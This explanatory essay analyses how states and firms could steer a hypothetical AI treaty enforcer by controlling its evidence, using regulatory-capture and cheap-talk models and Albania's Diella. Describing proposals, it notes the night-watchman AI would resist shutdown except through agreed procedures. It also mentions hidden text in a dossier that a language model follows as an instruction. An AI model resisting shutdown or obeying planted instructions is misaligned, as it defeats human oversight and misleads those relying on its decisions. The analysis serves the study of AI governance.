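# How interest groups could steer an AI enforcer by controlling its evidence

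## What an AI enforcer would do and what evidence it would need

An AI enforcer is an AI system with authority to detect and stop breaches of a short, fixed list of rules. The rules might forbid invading another country, releasing an engineered virus, or training an AI model above an agreed size. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes up in discussions of how rival states could avoid war or catastrophe as very powerful AI arrives. Part of its appeal is that bribes and threats against family, which can sway human officials, would not work on a machine.

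The enforcer would still have to find out what had happened. Most of what it learned about a secret training run would come from sources (states, firms and groups) that stand to gain or lose from its decision. Informational capture occurs when sources can steer the enforcer by controlling its evidence, without paying it or changing its goals. An enforcer that nobody can bribe might still be vulnerable to it.

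### The proposals

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a post by a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI well beyond human ability. "Night-watchman" refers to the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. The researcher would like an ASI to do that job between countries.

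In this scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, which is a year or two away, and researchers have basically solved alignment. A leading power or a coalition then builds the watchman, an AI enforcer that prevents invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leaves ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also block or audit training runs that might produce a competing superintelligence, and resist attempts to shut it down except through procedures settled in advance.

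The post then extends the list of duties to cover early claims to outer space and "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. Commenters objected that no major power would accept the longer list, which seems right. The narrow core is also easier for the enforcer to judge, because whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit is a question of fact, while honest observers can disagree about what counts as extortion.

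The post only briefly covers how the watchman would learn the facts. The researcher wants surveillance to be minimally intrusive, considers invasions easy to spot, and guesses that spotting bioterrorism, though trickier, is "ultimately not that hard". The procedures for difficult cases mostly concern what the rules mean, with a panel acting as a court. One variant adds checks and balances by having one system decide what to do, a second verify that the action falls within the watchman's remit, and a third carry it out. None of these systems is assigned to check whether the reported facts are true.

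Draft treaties go into much more detail about facts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and set up an international inspection agency. On "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, member states could, as a last resort, take protective actions ranging from cyber-sabotage to military strikes on hardware. The draft leaves these decisions to people, whereas an AI enforcer would make them itself, using the same evidence.

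Other proposals give the AI less authority. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that obey the state deploying them unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty, so they police only their own conduct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a mutually trusted AI system that could test each country's models without exposing their secrets. A machine is attractive here partly because it is extremely hard to find people whom all the major powers would trust as a third party. For that reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using tamper-resistant devices on AI chips instead.

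### Why people expect it to be incorruptible

Bribes work on officials who want something besides the success of their institution. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on how artificial general intelligence could make institutions last for millions of years, argues that designers could build AI systems to pursue an assigned goal far more single-mindedly than people, most of whom also care about survival, status or sex. Operators could test such a system in many simulated emergencies and reset it to a known state between tasks. Threats would also be less effective, because software with backups in many places is hard to destroy. A regime that automates its security forces no longer depends on human supporters who might switch sides.

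All of this assumes that somebody has solved alignment, and the paper's claim is about feasibility. Favouritism is harder to rule out than bribery. One commenter on the night-watchman post suggested that an ASI might provide "an impartial judge that is hard to sway". The commenter doubted that this would change much, because powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, even when suitable ones were available.

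A government has already advertised the same quality in a much more limited system. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI bot named Diella would manage and award public contracts. Diella would be "impervious to bribes, threats, or attempts to curry favour", according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). In BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM*, Rama also promised to "wipe out every potential influence on public biddings".

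That cannot be quite right, because the bidders supply the data Diella would use. Diella is to summarise applications and assess which bidder is best qualified "based on the data submitted", according to a New York Times report reproduced in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had still not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders, and that prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging other tenders. The case therefore does not test whether an AI official resists corruption in practice, but it does show how easily a promise about the official's motives turns into a promise about the whole process.

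Technical safeguards against corruption have a similar gap. To deal with AI systems whose values drift at random, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having many of them judge a case independently and taking the majority view. The paper also points out that error correction needs independent errors. For example, a meteor that hits a computer damages all the bits together, and no encoding inside that computer can save them. If a thousand copies of the enforcer receive the same forged shipping record, their errors aren't independent either, so a majority vote won't correct them.

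### The inputs, and who controls them

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to specifying the evidence an enforcer would need. It splits the job into checking that declared (self-reported) uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes six layers of verification for these tasks: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An enforcer's inputs would be roughly these six, plus filings and tests of the models.

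| Input | What it could reveal | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data (chip logs, network taps, power meters, cameras) | Chips doing more work, or different work, than the operator declared | The operator runs the site and the workload; control of the device depends on who makes, vets and guards it |
| Company and state filings | Where chips are, what they are doing, how large a planned run is | The laboratory under scrutiny, or its government |
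| Laboratory tests of models | What a model can do, and whether it is the model in actual use | The developer supplies the model and may help design the test |
| Intelligence from states | Hidden data centres and undeclared runs | The state that collected it, often a rival of the accused |
| Whistleblower reports and interviews | Violations that insiders have seen | The individual, though the employer decides who gets to see anything |

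Filings would make up much of the evidence. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, each state has 120 days to submit a register of its larger chip clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. Each state must also report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, and include the training code and an estimate of the total computation. The agency can catch false descriptions of declared runs by rerunning the workloads on its own machines, but it can't use this method to find undeclared runs.

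Sensors that the enforcer owned and guarded would make it less dependent on interested parties, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues warn that devices outside the chip have to infer its behaviour from signs such as power draw, which leaves significant error, and that tight verification might take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. Features inside the chip could be more precise, but they come through supply chains that the inspecting side may not trust. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. An enforcer that started work soon would therefore rely heavily on people and governments for evidence.

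Human institutions already rely on evidence from others. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They expect AI agreements to work in a similar way for states with weak intelligence services. A third country could trust the United States to catch Chinese violations, and China to catch American ones, because each has an interest in doing so. That interest is a good reason to expect a thorough search for violations, but a weaker reason to expect accurate reports, because it also rewards exaggeration.

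Whistleblowers are less obviously partisan, and the draft treaty calls both them and states' own intelligence gathering "a key source of information". Their value depends on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but a violator would use a small, carefully vetted team, and automation of AI research further reduces the number of people who know. Tests of models have a different weakness, because the tester has to be sure that the model being examined is the one the developer really uses. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of such tests was still at an early stage.

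A state can influence even an on-site inspection of itself. Under the draft treaty, the inspected state has a say in which inspectors come, and a majority of a 15-member council must approve a surprise inspection.

### From evidence to action

None of these inputs settles a case with certainty. Baker and colleagues remark that, since no check works perfectly, the conclusion will be a probability, such as a 90% chance that an actor is compliant. The standard tool for combining evidence into such a number is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*):

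posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports or counts against a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, even dramatic evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true.

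Suppose an enforcer polices a ban on large unauthorised training runs, and somebody accuses a laboratory of a breach. The enforcer's prior probability that an accused laboratory is in breach is 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. This figure and the costs below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The enforcer can intervene or stand by, and either can be a mistake. Suppose a missed breach causes a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful intervention, such as destroying an innocent laboratory's computers, causes a loss of 4. If the posterior probability of a breach is *p*, the expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*) from intervening and *p* from standing by. These are equal at *p* = 0.8, which is called the action threshold. Assuming the enforcer acts when there is a tie, it intervenes whenever *p* is at least 0.8.

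A posterior probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Starting from a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 16 to reach that level. A power reading that turns up in 80% of real breaches and 5% of innocent cases would be just enough. Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 4 each would also be enough, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. But if the second piece is a report from an intelligence agency that is passing on what the first agency's informant said, its ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 0.5.

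The ratio depends on the source's behaviour as well as the laboratory's. If a rival government would send the same alarming dossier whether or not the laboratory was guilty, the dossier has a ratio of 1. Suppose the enforcer treats a kind of dossier as having a ratio of 16 when the true figure is 2. It will intervene believing that the probability of a breach is four in five when it is really one in three, so two of every three interventions will hit an innocent laboratory. This will happen even though the enforcer has the goals its designers intended and multiplies correctly.

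The weights given to the two errors are also open to question. The notes to the draft treaty compare creating even one superintelligence outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who believes that might well reverse the weights and treat a missed breach as four times as bad as a wrongful intervention. The threshold for intervening would then fall to 0.2, which equals the prior, so the enforcer would act on every accusation unless the accused produced evidence of innocence.

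A real enforcer would have more than two options. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary shutdown of the suspect's computers, and partial penalties. These would prevent some mistakes, but the accused would be the one providing the clarification, and a temporary shutdown may be all a competitor wants.

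A source may want to trigger action against a rival or to prevent action against itself. With the original threshold of 0.8, prevention is easier. The accuser has to multiply the odds by 16, while the laboratory starts well below the threshold and only has to stay there. If the accuser's evidence multiplies the odds by exactly 16, one exculpatory document with a likelihood ratio of one half lowers the posterior from 0.8 to 0.67, and the enforcer does not act.

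The treaty is clearly meant to restrain accusers as well as violators. It forbids using protective actions as a pretext for seizing territory and lets states bring complaints about misuse. The same government can also fill both roles, since it might file the register of its own chips as well as a dossier on its neighbour's.

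## What counts as informational capture

Let *E* be the evidence the enforcer receives about a case, *E\** the evidence it would have if every source handed over everything it knew, and *a*(*E*) the decision the enforcer reaches from *E*. Informational capture occurs when a source deliberately uses its control of the evidence to make *a*(*E*) differ from *a*(*E\**) in a way that serves the source's interest. The decision rule *a*, which includes the enforcer's goals, action threshold and way of weighing evidence, stays the same, and nobody pays or threatens the enforcer.

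In the earlier case of the accused laboratory, the accusation barely raised the probability to the threshold of 0.8, and one exculpatory document lowered it below the threshold again. Suppose the accuser is a rival government that also holds that document. If the government withholds the document, the enforcer intervenes when it otherwise would not, even though everything it read was genuine.

Unlike informational capture, a bribe would give the enforcer a reason to want another outcome from the same evidence. Honest persuasion, like capture, changes the decision through evidence, but it moves *a*(*E*) towards *a*(*E\**). Ordinary error, such as a power meter drifting out of calibration, can produce the same wrong decision as capture without anyone choosing it. The error becomes capture if the operator notices that the drift is in its favour and keeps quiet.

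Hacking changes the rule *a* or alters the enforcer's records after they arrive. Forging a shipping record isn't hacking, because the software processes the false input correctly. A dossier with hidden text that a language model follows as an instruction is closer to hacking, because the text works regardless of the model's assessment of the laboratory. Corrupt designers also change the rule, but earlier, for instance by setting a threshold of 0.95 for one country's laboratories.

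Some cases fall awkwardly in between. Suppose honest designers use validation studies supplied by laboratories to decide how much weight the enforcer should give the laboratories' own tests. The enforcer then has a skewed rule, although nobody corrupted the people who wrote it. The laboratories captured the designers through the evidence the designers relied on. The definition therefore always applies to a particular decision-maker, and it helps to ask who supplies evidence to whom.

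### An honest principal and a bribable supervisor

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this kind of hierarchy. A firm holds a monopoly, an agency supervises it, and Congress sets the terms on which both get paid. Congress is honest by assumption and wants only to maximise social welfare. It lacks the time and expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency's reports.

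The firm's cost per unit is β − *e*, where β depends on its technology and *e* is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient (low β) or inefficient (high β), but Congress knows only the probability of each. The managers' disutility from effort, ψ(*e*), rises more and more steeply as effort increases. With some probability the agency finds proof of which technology the firm has, and otherwise it finds nothing. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and tell Congress that the search failed.

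An efficient firm would pay for that silence. Without proof, it can pass for an inefficient one by hitting the same cost target with less effort. If Δβ is the gap between the two technologies and *ē* is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm, the impostor saves

ψ(*ē*) − ψ(*ē* − Δβ)

Economists call this saving an information rent. Congress could take the rent away if it had the agency's proof, so the rent is the amount the firm stands to lose if the agency reports honestly.

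As an invented example, let ψ(*e*) = *e*²/2, *ē* = 5 and Δβ = 2. The rent is then 12.5 − 4.5 = 8. Favours cost the firm more than they are worth to officials. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1.25, the firm can offer at most 8 / 1.25 = 6.4, so Congress has to reward the agency by at least 6.4 for handing over proof. Congress can reduce this reward by requiring less effort from inefficient firms. With *ē* = 3, the rent falls to 4 and the largest bribe to 3.2, but inefficient firms now run at a higher cost. The paper's general result is that the best defence against capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake, although this weakens incentives to cut costs.

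Laffont and Tirole concede that a benevolent Congress is an oversimplification, since interest groups also try to influence legislators. But an AI enforcer would be designed to be benevolent, so the model arguably fits it better than it fits Congress. Interest groups in the model bribe only the agency, which controls what Congress learns.

The model assumes an honest Congress and doesn't compare it with a corrupt one. It proves that interest groups still want to influence officials lower down when those at the top are honest. It doesn't prove that groups would shift their spending downwards as the top became unbribable, but that is easy to infer, because they would have as much at stake in the decision as before. A payment to an inspector would then be both bribery of the inspector and informational capture of the enforcer.

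Laffont and Tirole consider monetary bribes uncommon and put more weight on future jobs, friendships, and an industry's willingness not to criticise an agency in public. Human inspectors who reported to an AI enforcer would face all of these inducements. Replacing the inspectors with AI systems would remove the job offers, but interest groups could still influence the people who install and calibrate the sensors.

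Another finding is that a group's power depends on what it wants as well as what it can pay, and that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant. This would favour laboratories with something to hide over rivals who want it exposed. A further finding is that opposing groups do not necessarily cancel each other out, because the inefficiencies they cause can add up.

### Soft capture

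A firm may be able to capture a regulator without a bribe. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) keeps the three tiers of government, regulator and firm, but lets the firm offer the regulator a free study. The regulator could produce its own signal about the firm's costs at a cost of *m*, while the firm can produce a less accurate one for free. The government pays the regulator *m* for a report because it can see that a report exists but cannot tell how good it is or who did the work.

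The regulator forwards the firm's study and keeps the money. The firm also gains, because a less precise signal leaves an efficient firm with a larger information rent. There is no side agreement to uncover, and nobody faces punishment for an inaccurate report. The firm supplies a study only because the regulator might otherwise run a better one, so the mechanism depends on the regulator having some capacity of its own.

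Suppose an inspectorate could test suspect laboratories with 95% accuracy, flagging 95% of violators and 5% of innocent laboratories. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the enforcer's probability of a violation from 0.2 to 0.83, which is enough to act. The inspectorate instead forwards the results of a 70% accurate test that the laboratory designed. A flag now has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and should raise the probability only to 0.37.

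If the enforcer mistakes this test for the better one, a guilty laboratory's chance of escape rises from 5% to 30%. If the enforcer discovers the switch, it can no longer act on a flag alone, and with no other evidence the guilty laboratory always escapes. Detecting soft capture therefore doesn't necessarily fix it. The analogy with Agrell and Gautier's model is limited, because the inefficient firm in that model earns no rent either way and so has no preference. An innocent laboratory would want the accurate test, since the enforcer's mistake would raise its risk of wrongful intervention from 5% to 30%.

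To counter capture, they propose giving the regulator a larger expected payment and more of a stake in the government's objective. They add that a government may find this too expensive and tolerate the capture instead.

The paper's real cases illustrate the model but don't test it. One is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 between 1971 and 2004 while the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million. The agency relied on standards that trade and professional associations had written. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, it relied on industry consultants, who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. Companies actually spent between $228 million and $278 million.

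Europe's association of grid operators began drafting common rules for electricity networks in July 2009, although the public agency formally responsible for them was not due to start work until March 2011. Sweden's energy regulator endorsed a scheme that the industry association had drawn up for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later pressed for an independent version, the regulator proposed one with the same structure and amounts.

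Under the definition, the vinyl chloride estimate counts as informational capture only if the industry knew better than it told the agency. The size of the error doesn't establish that, because firms may have found cheaper methods only once the rule forced them to look.

### When influence brings information

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, gives a reason for an enforcer not to protect itself by ignoring everything that interested parties submit. In Tai's model, an industry can spend money on pure rent-seeking, which only pulls an official towards its side, or on activity that does this and also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy. The prospect of influence can induce the industry to produce more information. A political principal therefore prefers an official who is open to the informative kind of influence but starts out more hostile to the industry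 than the principal is. It does not generally want one who shares its own views and is immune to capture.

Tai treats capture as a shift in the official's preferences, "apart from incentives or information", so this is not informational capture as defined here. The preferences of an enforcer with fixed goals could not shift in this way, and Tai's method for choosing an official does not carry over directly, but the incentive to produce evidence does. A government will pay for satellite surveillance of a rival, and a laboratory for a careful study of its own model, only if the results might change the enforcer's decisions. An enforcer that disregarded both kinds of evidence would be very hard to capture but would know very little.

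### Albania's AI minister

Diella, the Albanian AI minister, is the closest thing to a real case. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), the government promised tenders "100% free of corruption" when it announced the appointment, but gave no details about human oversight or safeguards against manipulation.

The Albanian Council of Ministers has described a more modest role for Diella, which will collect and process data to inform a human commission's final decision. That puts Diella in the position of the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, with bidders supplying its data. The officials who make the decision can be bribed as easily as before.

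Even this role was still mostly a plan in late 2026. Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, said in October that AI would enter public procurement that autumn, according to Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026). 24 Orë's *Rama* shows Prime Minister Edi Rama describing procurement run entirely through AI as an aim. On 17 November he presented a centralised purchasing system in which AI "will analyse risk", according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Diella appeared in a video to promote the reform, but none of the achievements it listed concerned tenders. They were more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents on a website for citizens' paperwork, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026).

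Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They allege that senior officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had indicted none of the accused and were still investigating. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

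If the allegations are true, they show a familiar kind of corruption, in which officials sell their control over contracts. They don't show anybody steering Diella through its evidence. Showing that would require comparing at least one of Diella's tender assessments with what it would have concluded from full information, and no such assessment is publicly known.

The case does show how closely related the different routes are. The New York Times report that Alfapress reproduced raised the worry that somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or have it use inaccurate data. Programming it that way would be corruption of its builders, while having it use inaccurate data would be informational capture if the data came from an interested party. AKSHI controls Diella and many of the government's other online systems, so a corrupt official there might be able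 to do either.

One allegation in the case fits the definition quite well, although it does not involve AI. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If so, the bodies hearing those appeals would have lost the complaints without anyone having to approach the bodies themselves. Although threats would not work on an AI enforcer, they can still work on the people who supply its evidence.

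### Skewed compared with what?

Evidence can only be skewed relative to some baseline. The full-information baseline, *a*(*E\**), is the decision the enforcer would make if it knew everything the sources know. It avoids the problems of two other baselines. If the baseline were the decision the enforcer would have made without the source's contribution, every report that changes a decision would count as capture, including a whistleblower's true one. Using the objectively correct decision would fail too, because every honest mistake would then count as capture.

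A government might report a competitor's secret training run solely to cripple that competitor. If the report is true and the enforcer would also have intervened with full information, this is not capture. The government's motive is a reason to check the report, but it doesn't make the report misleading.

Suppose the same government knows that one of its own laboratories has broken the same rule, but leaves this out of its declaration. The intervention against the competitor is still correct. The captured decision is the enforcer's failure to act against the government's own laboratory, and nobody would find it by re-examining the case against the competitor. A government could steer enforcement this way for years without making a false accusation.

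An enforcer can also intervene correctly by luck. If the government would have sent its dossier whether or not the competitor was guilty, a correct intervention is no evidence that the process was sound. The baseline is therefore better for testing how a source reports across many cases than for testing a single verdict.

A laboratory that hides a data centre and files nothing has evaded the enforcer rather than captured it, but filing a register that omits the data centre supplies misleading evidence and can capture the enforcer. The baseline must assume that the enforcer can process everything in *E\**, since a source might otherwise bury a damaging fact under thousands of pages.

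The case is harder when the source doesn't know the damaging fact either. A laboratory might choose a test that its model is likely to pass, run it once, and report the result faithfully. It has told the enforcer everything it knows, so *E* and *E\** are identical and the definition doesn't count this as capture. To cover this case, *E\** has to include what the laboratory would have learned from a test chosen by someone with no stake in the result. That makes the baseline less precise, because competent, disinterested testers can disagree about which test to run.

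Nobody can observe *E\** directly outside a model. Research on human regulators has the same difficulty, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have often responded by lowering their standards. They say a claim of capture should set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. It should also show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

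Showing that an industry benefited does not meet this standard, because an industry can gain from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that also serves the public. Showing motive is not enough either, since nearly everyone subject to a rule has one. Carpenter and Moss's favourite example of weak proof is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider proof of the industry's intent and action elusive even for the US board that once controlled entry into the airline industry, which is perhaps the best-supported American case of capture.

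The same caution should apply to an AI enforcer. If its interventions mostly helped one country, that would justify an investigation, but the other countries might have broken the rules more often. The full-information baseline replaces the public interest in the first requirement, and is easier to specify as long as the enforcer's rules are few and factual.

Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if it is not. Concealment by violators would usually be weak capture, because at worst the enforcer fails to act, much as if it didn't exist, although other states may have taken fewer precautions because they trusted it.

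False accusations can do more damage. In the earlier example of an overrated dossier, the enforcer intervened when the true probability of a breach was one in three. If a wrongful intervention causes a loss of 4 and a missed breach causes a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 2.7 from intervening and 0.33 from standing by. If most of the enforcer's cases were like that, the world would be better off without it.

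Causation might be easier to prove with an AI enforcer than with a human regulator. Carpenter and Moss note that scholars can almost never run a controlled experiment on a regulator's decision. Investigators could restore an AI enforcer to its state on the day it ruled, add the document that a government had held back, and see whether the decision changed. They would still have to find the document and show that the government had held it back on purpose.

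## Threat reports that the enforcer cannot check

A government that warns the enforcer about a rival's secret data centre may have excellent intelligence, or it may be exaggerating because it wants the rival punished. The enforcer often can't tell which, because it receives only the warning and has no access to the informant or the intercepted call behind it. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a claim that the sender loses nothing by making and the receiver cannot verify.

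Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that how much a biased source can credibly say depends on how far its wishes differ from the receiver's.

### A source with a known bias

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the simplest version of the model. A source learns how serious a threat is and sends a message to the enforcer, which then decides how strongly to respond. The severity *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The enforcer wants its response *y* to match the severity, so it loses (*y* − *t*)². The source wants the response to exceed the severity by a fixed bias *b*, so it loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

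Let *b* be 0.1, so the source wants a response of 0.6 to a threat of 0.5. The disagreement is mild, because both sides think worse threats deserve stronger responses and differ only about the level.

Exact reporting still breaks down. If the enforcer believed every report, the source would describe a threat of 0.5 as 0.6 and get the response it wanted. If the enforcer learned to subtract 0.1, the source would add 0.2. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour. However, there is always an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which no information gets through. The enforcer ignores every message, so the source might as well send the same one whatever it has seen.

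Vaguer messages can do better. Suppose the source says only whether the severity is below or above a cut-off *c*. After "below", the enforcer knows that the severity lies between 0 and *c*, so its best response is the midpoint, *c*/2. After "above", its best response is (*c* + 1)/2. A source that sees a threat exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would use one of them too often. Its ideal response at that point is *c* + *b*, which therefore has to lie halfway between the two responses:

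*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (*c* + 1)/2]

Solving this gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the enforcer responds with 0.15 to "below 0.3" and 0.65 to "above 0.3". At a severity of 0.3, the source wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At a severity of 0.2, it wants 0.3, so it would like to exaggerate slightly. But the only stronger message would bring a response of 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3".

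Adding a third message, such as "medium", doesn't work at this bias. The source stays honest at each cut-off only if every interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, but the whole range is only 1 long. In general, according to Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017), *p* messages can work only if 1/*p* is greater than 2*b*(*p* − 1). The following table applies that limit to several biases and gives the enforcer's average squared error when the source uses as many messages as it credibly can.

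| Source's bias | Most messages it can credibly use | Enforcer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches zero and only babbling remains. The enforcer then learns nothing from the source's reports, even if the source knows exactly how serious the threat is.

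### Real warnings that go unheard

An enforcer that knows the source's bias can correct for it, so exaggeration gains the source nothing on average. With a bias of 0.1, the enforcer's average response is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which equals the average severity. But threats of 0.95 and 0.35 both get a response of 0.65, which is far too weak for the first and far too strong for the second.

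The source is also worse off. Its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting exact severities. A government with good intelligence and slightly hawkish views would want to prove its honesty, but it cannot do so with reports that the enforcer has no way to check.

Informational capture requires decisions to move in the source's favour, so the result here is closer to ignorance than to capture. Capture becomes possible when the enforcer underestimates the source's bias. Suppose the true bias is 0.2 but the enforcer believes it is 0.1. The enforcer still answers the two messages with 0.15 and 0.65, but the source now says "above 0.3" about every threat worse than 0.2. The average response rises to 0.55, although the right average is still 0.5. A source that wants to steer the enforcer therefore has reason to hide its stake. The basic model excludes this possibility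 by assuming that everyone knows the bias, which is a strong assumption for governments and companies.

Decisions about intervention are often yes or no, and cheap talk can fail even more completely there. The earlier action threshold was 0.8 because a wrongful intervention was treated as four times as bad as a missed breach. For simplicity, suppose that a source's private evidence is equally likely to put the probability of a breach anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the source wants intervention above some lower threshold *s*. If some message triggers intervention, the source will send it whenever its evidence puts the probability above *s*. The message then reveals only that the probability is between *s* and 1, so the average probability given the message is (1 + *s*)/2.

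That average reaches 0.8 only if *s* is at least 0.6. A source that considers the two mistakes equally bad has an *s* of 0.5, so the average is 0.75 and the enforcer never intervenes based on its report, even when the source is 99% sure. Such a source is hardly malicious, and many people would find its weighting of the two errors more sensible than the enforcer's.

Longer relationships might help, because a source could build up a record of accurate warnings. But the enforcer would have to learn later which warnings were true, which is difficult if it ignored them or if its response destroyed the evidence. A second informant with opposite interests could also help in some cases.

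### Paying to be believed

A source can sometimes recover credibility by spending a lot to send its warning. In signalling models, spending is informative when it is worthwhile only for a group whose message is true. Political economists have used this idea to explain why interest groups spend so much on lobbying and campaigns. *Information and Influence* (Austen-Smith, 1992) models a group that can buy policy-relevant information and then lobby legislators with it, both when a committee drafts a proposal and when the legislature votes. *Campaign expenditures, contributions and direct endorsements* (Potters, Sloof and van Winden, 1997) applies a costly signalling model to groups that try to influence voters.

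An invented example shows how this might work for an enforcer. A government knows whether a rival's laboratory has broken the limit on training runs. If the laboratory is guilty, intervention removes a real danger and is worth 10 to the government. If it is innocent, intervention only sets back a competitor and is worth 3. In this example, the enforcer will act on any report it finds credible.

If a report costs less than 3, the government sends one whether or not the laboratory is guilty, so the enforcer learns nothing from it. If the cost is between 3 and 10, the government sends only true reports, so the enforcer can believe them. Above 10, the government doesn't report even real breaches. With a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, a report needs a likelihood ratio of 16, so if sources report every real breach, the cost only has to deter 15 out of every 16 false accusations.

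All of this works only if a true accusation is worth more to the source than a false one. A company that would gain as much from shutting down an innocent competitor as a guilty one would pay the same to accuse either, so no price would separate its honest reports from its dishonest ones.

Charging every state the same price for a report would also silence the poorest sources without deterring false reports from the richest. Suppose the price is 5. A small state may have only 2 to spend, so it can't send a true warning even if the warning is worth 10 to its safety. A superpower may barely notice the 5, so it sends false reports too. The enforcer could charge rich states more, but to set the right price it would need to know both their wealth and their stakes. Charging also creates a free-rider problem, because if ten states would benefit from the same warning, each has a reason to wait for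 another to pay for it.

Proving a claim can already harm an intelligence agency, even though nobody charges it a fee. To convince an outsider, the agency may have to show how it learned a secret, and that can end its access to the secret.

### What states tell nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with these problems for decades. Until the early 1990s, it mainly inspected the nuclear activities that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was found to have hidden a large weapons programme from the agency's inspectors. The agency then searched harder for secret activities and relied more on information from outsiders, according to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012). Most of that information is public, but some is intelligence that one government supplies about another.

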